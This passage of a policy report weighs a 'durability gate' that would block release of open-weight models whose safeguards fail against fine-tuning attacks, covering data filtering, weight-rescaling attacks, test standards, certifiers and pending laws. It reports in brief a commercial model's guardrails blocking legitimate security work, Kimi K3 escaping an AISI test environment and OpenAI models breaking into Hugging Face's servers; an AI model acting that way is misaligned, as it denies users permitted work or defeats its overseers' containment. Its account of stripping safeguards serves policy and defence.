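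Durable safeguards were also missing from commercial releases in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared eight leading AI developers that year. Seven of them (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) had released the weights of at least one model, and the institute recorded "no tamper-resistant safeguards" for all seven. That may be slightly harsh on OpenAI, which had filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data. Tencent and Moonshot have since cut their models' cyber abilities, but those cuts would count as durable safeguards only if they survive fine-tuning.

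### The reply from data filtering

The best reply to these results is that the broken defences mostly tried to hide or suppress something a model had already learned. Filtering keeps the model from learning it, and in O'Brien and colleagues' own tests it resisted tampering for nearly 10,000 steps, far longer than TAR did. Neither *TamperBench* nor *A Few Steps Further* tested a filtered model, so their results don't weaken this evidence.

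In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues posted a direct challenge, the preprint *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Rosati had also led the work on RepNoise. The preprint's main argument is that a model's lack of information does not determine how quickly it can learn.

A model can contain no information about the correct answers and still learn them quickly. Suppose a model has a single weight, a, and answers a × x when the correct answer is x, which is either 1 or −1. If the developer releases it with a = 0, it always answers 0, whatever the correct answer is. Its error is ½(a − 1)², so one training step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, and every answer is then correct. A language model that knows a lot of ordinary biology might also learn the dangerous part quickly, though almost certainly not in one step.

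The team then re-tested the *Deep Ignorance* models. They rescaled some of the weights in a way that leaves every answer the same but changes how quickly fine-tuning works. An attacker can do this with one pass through part of the model and no extra data or training. They fine-tuned each model for 293 steps and repeated the experiment with three seeds. The table gives the average percentage of biology questions each model answered correctly afterwards.

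| Model | Questions used in training | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

On the training questions, rescaling brought the filtered model level with the unfiltered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once a tester allows for this effect. That conclusion is too strong for their results on the held-back questions, where the gap between the two models shrank from 14.7 points to 6.0. Those questions are the better guide to danger, because a model can memorise the answers it trains on. The remaining gap is also uncertain, however, because there were only three seeds and the filtered model's results had a spread of about five points.

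There are other reasons for caution. The attack was far shorter than O'Brien and colleagues' longest one, and the mathematical argument about rescaling applies to plain gradient descent, the simplest training method. The slowed-down model's 42.7 per cent is also odd, because its unfiltered original had scored above 50 per cent on the standard biology questions before any attack, and the rescaling should not have changed its answers. The two teams may have measured knowledge differently.

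Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can still slow an attacker. They rightly object to certifying a model just because the information is missing. A fair test has to let the attacker rescale the weights first and then measure the safeguard against the fastest attack that results. To find out how much durability filtering adds, researchers should repeat the full 10,000-step attack on both models with rescaling allowed, using the harder biology test on which the filtered models originally did no better than chance.

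## Requiring a result or requiring a technique

Legislators could write a durability gate as a performance standard, which would let developers choose any safeguard that withstands attacks within the set budget. They could instead write a technique mandate, which would prescribe a safeguard such as filtering hazardous biology out of the training data. No technique is dependable enough to mandate yet, so a performance standard is the better choice for now. Its main weakness is that developers can learn to pass a known test without making their models much safer.

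### Two kinds of rule

*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) defines a performance standard as one that specifies the outcome and leaves the means to the company. A design or technology-based standard instead specifies exactly how to comply. The article summarises a workshop of American regulators and researchers, who acknowledged that most real rules fall somewhere between the two.

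Performance standards can be loose or tight. A loose railway rule might require a company to stop trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard, while a tight one might require it to keep them at least three feet from the track. The EU code's "sufficiently robust" is loose. A limit of 60 points after an attack of 5 × 10²¹ operations would be tight. Developers would know exactly what they had to achieve, but the regulator would have to choose the right numbers.

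The workshop also distinguished limits based on acceptable risk from limits based on what known technology can achieve. A regulator who based the limit on today's safeguards would approve weak ones, while one who based it on risk might approve none.

A performance standard can, in practice, require a specific technique. If only filtered models could pass a biology gate, every developer would have to filter, even if the rule didn't mention filtering.

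### How American law tests a child-resistant cap

The American rule on child-resistant packaging is a tight performance standard. Under a 1970 law, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can require such packaging for medicines and other household substances that could seriously harm children under five. Manufacturers may use any design that passes the rule's test.

In the test described in the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015), testers hand packages to pairs of children aged 42 to 51 months, in a familiar place such as their nursery school, and ask the children to open them. The children may bang the packages, pry at them and watch each other. After five minutes, the tester opens a package in front of any child who has not succeeded, mentions that they can use their teeth, and gives them five more minutes. According to the commission's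 *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*, at least 85 per cent of the children must fail to open the package in the first five minutes, and at least 80 per cent over the full ten.

Testers start with 50 children and add groups of 50, up to 200 children in total, only if the result is unclear. A package meets the ten-minute limit after the first group if no more than 5 of the 50 children open it, and fails if 15 or more do. A package that exactly 20 per cent of all children could open would have about a 4.8 per cent chance of meeting the limit at this stage, so borderline packages rarely pass early. A tester of model safeguards could similarly save computing by repeating only the attacks that came close to the limit.

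The demonstration is also worth copying, because it measures how well a package holds after someone has shown the child how to open it. The equivalent for a model is to give the tester a published attack. But the pass rates would be far too lenient for open weights, where one successful attacker can share the result with everyone else.

The packaging rule seems to have worked. The Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996) reports a study that attributed to the rule a 45 per cent fall in yearly deaths of young children from swallowing prescription drugs, or about 460 lives saved since 1974. The study came from the Commission, which had an interest in the result, but a medical journal published it.

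### The adult test and the usefulness floor

A package that nobody could open would pass the child test, so the rule also requires a test with 100 adults aged 50 to 70. At least 90 per cent must open the package within five minutes, then open and properly close an identical one within one minute. Adults who can't open the first package try two ordinary ones, and testers leave them out of the count if they can't manage those either.

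The adult test corresponds to U in the gate's formula, the lowest useful score the rule allows. Adults also try ordinary packages, which shows whether they have trouble with the special cap or with caps in general. A tester can make the same distinction by comparing the protected model with an unprotected copy.

In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), Coglianese uses packaging as an example of tunnel vision, in which a regulator pursues one goal and overlooks others. In his account, the first rule required only child resistance, and frustrated adults left the bottles open. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) gives a more instructive history, in which the rule before 1995 already had an adult test, but the adults were aged 18 to 45. Even in that age group, 22 to 64 per cent of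 800 people found typical packages difficult to use, depending on the type of package. In a study of about 2,000 cases in which children had swallowed medicines, 18 per cent of the reclosable containers had caps that were already off or loose. The Commission added older adults to the test to exclude the designs that were hardest to use.

Requiring a minimum level of usefulness protects safety as well as convenience. If a tamper-resistant model is noticeably worse than its rivals, as TAR's was, many people will download a less protected one. The regulator also has to measure the right kind of usefulness. A test of general knowledge in English could miss damage to a model's ability to use minority languages or teach ordinary biology.

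### The case for testing results

The usual argument for performance standards is that they let companies look for the cheapest way to comply and change methods when a better one appears. Methods for protecting open-weight models have changed quickly. Tamirisa and colleagues published TAR in August 2024, outside researchers had broken it by December, and filtering gave much better results the next year. If legislators had mandated TAR in 2024, developers might still have to use a method that makes models less useful and does not withstand ordinary fine-tuning.

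Under a results rule, the regulator must also decide how much safety it wants. Some of the workshop's participants said prescriptive rules could be a "fig leaf", because nobody may know how well the prescribed method works. A regulator could require filtering for years without anyone measuring how quickly an attacker can retrain a filtered model.

But there is little evidence that performance standards work better than the alternatives. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead found no systematic study comparing them. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) still described the case for performance standards as largely theoretical, and warned that they can work badly when regulators cannot define, measure or monitor performance.

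A regulator can measure a factory's pollution directly with a monitor in the chimney, but has to rely on predictions when trying to prevent a rare disaster. A durability test also produces a prediction, because the tester infers from simulated attacks what real attackers could do. The workshop's participants worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a company interprets its models and data in ways that favour its own approach. TAR's original average, which was taken mostly over near-copies of one attack, shows how this can happen without dishonesty.

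### Training against the test

In the 1990s, manufacturers of heavy-duty diesel engines programmed them to meet American emissions limits in tests but pollute more on the road. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, report that this released more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later deceived regulators in much the same way for nearly seven years, with cars that emitted more than 40 times the limit on the road. The law already banned such "defeat devices", as The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* notes, but the ban alone did not prevent the deception.

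A model developer can simulate the regulator's published attacks in training and get a misleading pass without cheating. Banning such training would be a mistake, because researchers also use it to improve their defences. The regulator needs to find out whether the protection also works against attacks the developer has not seen.

The packaging test is entirely public, down to the words the testers use, but this does little harm. No child may test more than two packages, so manufacturers cannot tune a cap to one group of children, and small children don't learn from earlier testers how to open it. A cap that resists one panel will therefore probably resist the next. This is less true of models, because people who attack them learn from one another.

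### The case for mandating a filter, and its limits

Checking whether a developer has filtered its data is easier than measuring how well a safeguard resists attack, because the result doesn't depend on how hard a tester tried to break the model. An auditor can inspect the list of search terms, the software's logs and the number of documents removed, then rerun the filter on a sample of the data.

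Requiring a specific technique could also help small developers. Workshop participants noted that some companies, particularly small ones, would rather be told what to do than pay to work it out. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtering run for *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost about $7,900 at $2.74 per chip per hour. A developer can budget for that, whereas searching for a safeguard that will pass a difficult test could take any amount of time and money.

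Developers would also have to disclose more. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they evaluated the results. A collection of the removed documents would be useful to an attacker, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs for safety, so auditors would have to see the details in confidence.

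Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead suggest that design standards might be preferable when the risk is high and existing technologies are known to work well. The risk from biological weapons is high, but filtering is not yet known to work well. Researchers dispute how much durability it adds, it is less promising against hacking, and users can supply the missing facts in a prompt.

Developers might also comply without making their models much safer. A company could keep perfect logs of a filter that missed hazardous documents in other languages, or filter the original data and later train the model on text about the same subject written by another model. Legislators could add a clause to close each gap, but an auditor who confirmed compliance with those clauses would still not know whether the finished model was dangerous.

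A mandate written with closed models in mind could even require safeguards that developers of open-weight models cannot implement. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists usage monitoring as a safeguard, but acknowledges that it is often infeasible for these developers.

### Three combined designs

**A listed technique with a rebuttable presumption.** The regulator lists filtering as an accepted technique, and a developer who follows the specification counts as compliant unless somebody shows that the safeguard fails. Suppose the developer of Larch, the hypothetical model with a limit of 60, filters its data as specified, but a tester raises Larch's score to 70 within the attack budget. The presumption then no longer applies, and the developer may not publish. Developers who use a different method could still qualify by passing the test. Some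 existing rules have "equivalency clauses" that similarly let a company depart from the prescribed design if it can show comparable performance.

Evidence against a safeguard is of little use once the weights are public, so the rule would need a challenge period before release, perhaps 90 days, and funding for outsiders to attack the model. If nobody tested the safeguard, the presumption would in effect just require developers to use a particular technique.

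**A required process with published results.** *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gives this kind of rule its name. A regulator could require developers of open-weight models to run certain kinds of attack, record what they tried, and publish the model's scores on harmful and useful tasks at several budgets. Readers could then see roughly where each safeguard fails. But without a pass mark, a developer could publish a terrible result and still release the weights.

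**Secret attacks, refreshed each year**

The regulator publishes the budget, the limits and the kinds of tampering it will try, but keeps the attack data, the settings and some of the methods secret. Each year it releases the old attacks for developers to practise on and prepares new ones. If the published attacks raise Larch's score to 50 but the secret ones raise it to 64, Larch fails. If both sets work equally well on an unprotected copy, the 14-point gap suggests that much of Larch's resistance worked only against attacks its developer knew about.

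Developers would learn a little about the secret attacks from every failure, so the regulator would have to limit retries. It should also let an independent reviewer examine disputed results, because a developer cannot find mistakes in a test it has not seen. Preparing new material could be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 to create the hazardous-knowledge questions and documents that their tests drew on. Repeating a few old attacks every year would keep the results comparable.

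### What suits an immature field

A required process with secret attacks is the best starting point. A presumption depends on knowing that a technique works, and a simple pass mark depends on knowing that the test predicts what real attackers can do. Researchers are not yet very confident of either. Published results from many models would help them find out, and secret attacks would make those results harder to game.

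For models above the danger threshold, a failed test should also block release. One successful attack within the budget is strong evidence against a safeguard, even if the rest of the test is crude. A pass is weaker evidence that the safeguard works, so the regulator should require a score well below the limit until outside testers have more experience.

The packaging law suggests how the regulator could add techniques later. Before requiring special packaging for a substance, the Consumer Product Safety Commission must find that the technology exists or can be developed. When the Commission voted on the new adult test in January 1995, Commissioner Mary Sheila Gall said that the decision covered only closures that would be commercially available when the rule took effect, according to the Commission's *CPSC Votes To Make Packaging Child Resistant And Easy To Open* (1995). An AI regulator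 could likewise give filtering a presumption for biology once independent testers had confirmed that it works on large models, and leave cyberattacks off the list until developers had a technique that worked.

The regulator should keep the list of techniques and the test attacks in guidance that it can revise quickly. *Beyond the Binary* warns that formal international standards move too slowly for advanced AI, and a technique written into a statute could be just as slow to change after attackers found an easy way around it.

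## Who could certify that safeguards last

No existing body has everything it needs to certify that a model's safeguards will last. Developers have the weights and the staff, but they want their models to pass. Government institutes in Washington and London have skilled testers but can't block a release. The European Union's AI Office has the strongest powers, but it does not approve models in advance. American legislators have mostly relied on auditors who report what they find. None of the laws or bills discussed here specifically requires anyone to test whether safeguards survive fine-tuning.

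### What a certifier needs

A certifier needs the weights and the safeguard's design before the public gets the model. AISI has pointed out that an auditor who can only send prompts cannot assess a modified model. A test that starts after release is too late to prevent it.

Computing power is the easiest requirement to meet, since even a small agency could afford two hundred long attacks. Hazardous test material is harder to get. To attack a biology safeguard properly, testers need the kind of documents an attacker would collect, and O'Brien and colleagues kept theirs private for safety. American law classifies much of what is known about designing nuclear weapons, so a private firm would need security clearances to test safeguards in that area. A successful attack also shows that a model is too dangerous to publish and leaves testers with a copy stripped of its safeguards, so they have to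 guard their computers about as well as a leading developer does.

The certifier also needs people who can break safeguards, enough independence to report what they find, and legal authority to refuse a release. The table compares the main candidates, including two that exist only in bills before Congress.

| Possible certifier | Gets the weights before release? | Can block a release? | Is durability part of its job? |
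|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | Only its own | If it chooses |
| A private evaluator working for the developer | If the contract allows | No | If the contract covers it |
| CAISI, the US government institute | By agreement | No | Not specifically |
| AISI, the UK government institute | By agreement | No | It does research on the subject |
| The EU AI Office | It can demand access | Yes, but it gives no advance approval | Yes, through the code of practice |
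| California's designated verifiers | If a developer hires one and agrees | No | Not specifically |
| Illinois's independent auditors | Not specifically | No | Not specifically |
| Licensed verifiers under the proposed FRONTIER Act | They could request access | No, but the Commerce Secretary could | Regulations could add it |
| The National Security Agency (NSA) under the proposed Secure AI Act | Yes, at least 21 days before | No | Not specifically |

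### Developers and the evaluators they hire

A developer knows its safeguard better than anyone and can test it early, while faults are still easy to fix. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss shows that a developer can run a serious worst-case test on its own model. But TAR's original evaluation missed important faults that emerged only when outsiders repeated it, even though the researchers had no product launch to worry about. During the European debate over outside evaluation, Yoshua Bengio argued that companies should not "grade their own homework", according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

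Private evaluators already do some of this work. FAR.AI and Apollo Research tested Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling models before release, and SecureBio worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss. These evaluators have useful expertise, but the developer decides what they see and how long they have.

Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro is a fairly encouraging example from China, because Concordia criticised DeepSeek's safeguards even though DeepSeek had commissioned the assessment. However, Concordia was not a complete outsider, as it had helped write the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines. DeepSeek's own ethics committee also decides on releases.

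### Government institutes and the AI Office

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to CSIS. CAISI could use these agreements to tell a developer that a safeguard fails, but it could not stop the developer from releasing the model. CSIS does not list agreements with Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which have all released open-weight models.

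Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, also relies on cooperation. It invites developers to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The resulting framework exempts American open-weight models, so government testers get little practice on the models that would need proof of tamper resistance.

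The UK's AISI has more direct experience of the problem because its researchers helped build and attack the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. That involvement is also a reason not to make it the only judge of filtered models. Developers work with it voluntarily, and it has no legal power to demand weights or forbid a release.

Since August 2026, the EU AI Office has had the power under the AI Act to demand access to a general-purpose model, appoint outside experts to test it, and tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Its remit covers durability because the code of practice names fine-tuning attacks. But a developer does not need the Office's permission to publish, so the Office would have to notice a weak safeguard and act before the weights' release.

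The code also requires companies to use outside evaluators. According to CSIS, a company is exempt if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if it can't find adequate experts. The first exemption is poorly suited to open-weight models, because two models can behave alike on release even though one loses its safeguards much faster under fine-tuning. The second could leave models without outside testing simply because qualified evaluators are scarce.

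### State laws on auditors

California has started by regulating the auditors. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813, as reproduced by the legislation tracker GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The state will approve the verifiers but not endorse the models they assess, and developers do not have to hire a verifier to release a model.

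Under an earlier version of SB 813, a commission would have written an "advanced safety standard" with criteria for a model's robustness, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A durability test would have fitted well in that standard. The final law has no such standard, and in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the law a voluntary framework. A verifier could still propose durability tests among its methods when it applies to the state.

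Developers have one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, a court can treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This rewards careful developers, but it also encourages careless ones to look for an easy audit.

AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to offer or carry out the audits it covers from 1 January 2029, and bars them from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An earlier draft also barred them from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. The official summary of the final law does not include this restriction, so an auditor could apparently join a developer soon after approving its model.

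Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Similar requirements were dropped from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act before they became law, according to CSIS, so the Illinois rule was an achievement. But the state does not license the auditors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so developers have a wide choice of auditor.

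### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would create two kinds of outside review for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. One is a yearly audit of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, required for those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The audit would cover the durability of safeguards only if the developer's framework made a promise about it.

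Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a federally licensed verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were adequate. The June discussion draft applied this requirement to large frontier developers generally, according to Future of Privacy Forum. Under the July bill, a company below either threshold could publish the weights of a dangerous model without retaining a licensed verifier.

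The bill treats precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could therefore accept a weak safeguard on a very useful model, which a release rule with a fixed limit on harmful performance would not allow.

The bill does not mention tamper resistance, but a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the verifiers' assessments, and these could include hostile fine-tuning. The bill also calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk for a "substantial modification," and it lists releasing weights as an example. The developer would then have to publish its risk assessment, but it could do so at the same time as it releases the weights.

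Verifiers could not block a release themselves. If one concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's release or development. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Orders would normally cover fine-tuned copies too. They would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them, so anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

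A suspension before release could work as a refusal. However, a weak safeguard might not count as an imminent risk if nobody has yet tried to misuse the model. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and welcomed the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier. A requirement to prove durability before release would depend on such a power.

The bill has not advanced far. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a vote in December. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if it has not passed by then. If it passed, states could no longer require developers to obtain a safety certificate before releasing a model, so neither California nor Illinois could turn its audit law into a condition for release.

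### What a 21-day deadline does to the test

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the NSA, America's electronic intelligence agency, a model's weights and the software needed to run them at least 21 days before release. The bill covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on seriously dangerous tasks, according to King & Spalding. That wording suits open weights well, because a developer could not avoid the requirement by adding refusals that anyone can remove.

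The NSA's findings would only be advice, and the developer could release the model before testing was finished. The bill sets a fine of at least $100,000 a day for failing to provide access, but the Attorney General would first have to give notice and allow seven days to comply. A developer could therefore publish the weights, wait for the notice and then hand them over, apparently without paying a fine. The government could still use its findings to get the developer to change a closed model, but it would be too late to withhold weights that were already public.

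Even with full cooperation, a deadline limits how much work testers can put into an attack. RAND's third class of attacker has ten experienced professionals working for several months. Three months would be 30 person-months of work, and a ten-person team would complete less than a quarter of that in 21 days. Finishing on time would take about 43 people, even if they could divide the work perfectly. The testers need the time mainly to understand the safeguard and think of ways round it, since 64 H100s could run 100 long attacks on the 49-billion-parameter model in about four days.

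The testing period should therefore begin only when the testers have everything they asked for, and the release should wait if time runs out before they finish. The developer would need a right of appeal, because a regulator could otherwise block a release by never finishing the test.

### Lenient auditors and wrong certificates

Developers who choose their own certifiers can shop around. Suppose three firms each have a 20 per cent chance of missing an attack that ought to fail a model. If the developer may hire them one after another and show the regulator only a favourable report, its chance of getting a wrong pass is:

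1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49 per cent

If all three must test the model and any one of them can fail it, the chance of a wrong pass is:

0.2³ = 0.8 per cent

These figures hold only if the firms' mistakes are independent. Real testers read the same papers and would often miss the same attack, so the gap would be smaller. Even so, the developer should have to register every test before it starts and disclose every result.

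SB 813's criteria and the FRONTIER Act both rule out paying an auditor according to the result. This prevents the most direct kind of pressure, but an auditor who gives a client a failing result may not get next year's contract. Fathom favours a competitive market in which the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves unreliable. Competition might improve the methods, but it will also reward speed and leniency as long as developers are the customers.

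The law also has to decide who pays when a certificate is wrong. Unlimited liability would drive most testers away. If a firm charges $500,000 for a certificate and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a mistake leads to $1 billion of damage, the expected cost is $1 million, twice the fee. Few such firms could pay a $1 billion claim, and insurers would have almost no past cases to set premiums from.

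The bill, by contrast, would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A verifier whose carelessness contributed to $1 billion of damage from a cyberattack would owe the victims nothing. It could lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, but it would have a defence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. That encourages honest warnings, but it could also encourage verifiers to list every imaginable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to spot. A better rule for a durability gate would protect testers who miss a genuinely new attack and hold them liable, up to a cap, for skipping an attack that the protocol required.

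### Too few testers, and no shared certificates

The drafters of these rules seem to expect a shortage of qualified firms. The FRONTIER Act would give developers a year to hire a verifier after the government first licensed one with capacity for the work, so the duty might not begin for a long time. Congress would get an annual report on whether there were enough verifiers and whether they were independent of the industry. Independence will be difficult in such a small field. Some of the researchers who broke TAR worked at Google, which publishes its own open-weight models.

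Testing the same model separately in several countries would waste testers' time, but countries have no arrangement for recognising one another's durability certificates, as they do, within limits, for smartcards and similar products under Common Criteria. Differences between AI rules would make such an arrangement harder. The EU's main duties start at a lower compute threshold than the American ones, and CSIS finds that the EU's rules also cover more kinds of risk. California has taken a small step towards recognition by telling its agency to accept, where practicable, audits prepared for substantially similar requirements.

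A national security export order like the one that covered two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 could also keep British or European testers from examining American weights before release. If one country refuses to certify a model but another allows its release, people everywhere can download it, so countries would have to recognize each other's failing results as well as passing ones.

### A workable division of labour

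The developer should run the entry check and the first round of attacks, then hand over the weights, the design, its test records and a copy of the model from before it added the safeguard. A government institute such as CAISI or AISI should keep the hazardous material and the secret attacks, and assign at least two private teams to each model. Developers would pay into a common fund and would not choose their teams. King & Spalding reports that some leading AI companies have proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could collect the fees, but it should not set the attack budget, because its members would share an interest in keeping that budget small.

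The developer would then need a regulator's approval to publish the weights. In Europe the regulator could be the AI Office, if legislators gave it the power to approve models in advance. In the United States it could be the Commerce Department, with the power to refuse even when no catastrophe was imminent. Keeping the decision separate from the testing would let the testing teams report a broken safeguard without also having to defend delaying a release.

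The weakest point is the supply of good testers. Legislators can give a regulator the power to refuse a release, and they can make developers pay for tests, but they can't quickly produce people who can break an unfamiliar safeguard. Two mediocre teams could both pass a poorly protected model, and their reports might look much like those of two excellent teams. The regulator could screen teams by giving them protected models with known flaws, such as the original TAR models, and rejecting any team that failed to break them. But passing would show only that a team could find weaknesses like those already known, and a new safeguard may fail in a way nobody has seen.

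## Whether the gate would amount to a ban on open weights

Supporters of a durability gate should concede that it forbids the release of every model it covers if no safeguard survives the required attack budget. Whether that amounts to a ban on open weights depends on how many models the gate covers, which the regulator decides by setting the capability threshold.

### The argument in exact form

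Let S(M) be a model's harmful score in the stripped-model test, T the danger threshold and B the attack budget. The gate stops model M when both of these statements are true:

- S(M) > T
- No available safeguard keeps M at or below T, against every attack costing up to B, while leaving M useful enough.

If the second statement is true of every model, the gate stops exactly the models that score above T, as a simple capability bar would. Outside testers have broken most safeguards with attacks that needed very few resources, so the second statement is probably true today for almost any budget worth setting. Filtering hazardous biology out of training data may be an exception at small budgets.

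The critics are therefore right about the models the gate covers. But a developer whose model scores below T can still publish it, even if its refusals can be removed in minutes. Critics who call the gate a ban on open weights in general also have to show that T is low enough to cover most of the open models people want.

### Three versions of the rule

Suppose a broad gate covers any model at least as dangerous as gpt-oss was after OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning, and a narrow gate covers only models that reach OpenAI's "High" level after testers remove their safeguards. Suppose also that a strict budget lets testers spend $1 million per attack, and a lenient one lets them spend $500.

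Even $500 buys a fairly long attack. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 95 billion active weights, going by its name. An attack as long as the ones on the *Deep Ignorance* models would take:

6 × 95 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations

That is about 119 hours on one H100, or $325 at $2.74 an hour, though a model this large would need many chips at once and cost more in practice.

| Version | Present open-weight models it would probably stop | Way through for their developers |
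|---|---|---|
| Broad and strict | gpt-oss, Inkling, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and most other leading models | None known |
| Narrow and strict | Kimi K3, and perhaps a few others near the frontier, such as GLM-5.3 | None known |
| Narrow and lenient | The same models as the narrow and strict version | Possibly a filtered version, for biology only |

These are estimates, because hardly any developer has published a stripped-model test. The estimate for gpt-oss is the firmest, because OpenAI tested it and found it to be below "High". The case for including Kimi K3 is indirect, because it rests on two results that don't measure how much the model would help a criminal. The Wire China reports that Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a coding leaderboard within a day of its release, and according to Ding and Anderson it broke out of a test environment run by the UK's AI Security Institute.

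Cutting the budget from $1 million to $500 would not let any of the models in the table pass, because ordinary refusals fail at either level. It would only give their developers a better chance of passing with a new version. Passing at $500 would also be very weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker with $10,000, so the lenient gate might avoid being a ban by approving models that are still dangerous.

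A badly chosen trigger could make the gate almost irrelevant. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the largest Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 was estimated to have used about 2 × 10²⁵ training operations. A gate that used SB 1047's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations would therefore not cover Kimi K3.

### The critics

Opponents of SB 1047 argued in 2024 that developers cannot answer for what other people do to a model. This is a stronger objection to liability after a disaster than to a durability gate. A developer sued over a modified copy has to guess which modifications a court will consider foreseeable. Under a gate, it knows the attack budget in advance and has met its duty once the model passes. Developers can also easily foresee that people will remove a model's refusals, since people routinely do this to popular models. But the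 opponents had a point about feasibility, because if nobody knows how to make a model withstand tampering, requiring developers to do so would in practice ban them from publishing the weights.

The industry letter of 24 July 2026 responded to a more immediate threat. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 had approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, and that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter by 3 August.

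*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a signed statement published by Microsoft, argues that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and give customers control over their own data. It concedes that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". It says prohibition is the wrong response because defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

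A model's refusals can obstruct defenders' legitimate security work. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test, Hugging Face tried to investigate with a commercial model, but its guardrails blocked the work. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, as The Indian Express reports. A closed model with fewer restrictions for vetted defenders might have worked just as well.

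The letter doesn't discuss tamper resistance, and a narrow gate would leave intact most of what the letter defends. One signatory, EleutherAI, helped build the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models, so a group can clearly oppose broad restrictions and still work on durable safeguards. The gate is harder to reconcile with the letter on "demonstrated harms", because testing a model with its safeguards stripped demonstrates an ability before anyone has used it. But a regulator who waited for an actual attack could not recall the weights afterwards.

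In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restriction may move risk around instead of reducing it. If people cannot get open models legally, they may turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services or providers outside Western regulation, where nobody can audit what they do. He also emphasises the harm to poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs, so downloading a trained model is often the only realistic way for a government to have one it controls.

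The point about poorer countries is a strong reason to keep the threshold high. The evidence for displacement is weaker, because much of it concerns smuggled chips and employees who use prohibited chatbots, and neither case is much like a terrorist looking for a model without safeguards. Gomes is also right that fine-tuning can defeat the safeguards of closed models when their developers offer it as a service, but those developers can inspect the training data and close the account.

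He proposes to govern the chips instead. New hardware would keep signed records of large training runs, and the most capable models would run only on approved installations. But removing a safeguard takes very little computing, as he acknowledges, so a record of large runs would miss it. A model tied to approved installations would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. For the most capable models, his alternative could be at least as restrictive as a durability gate.

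### The defenders

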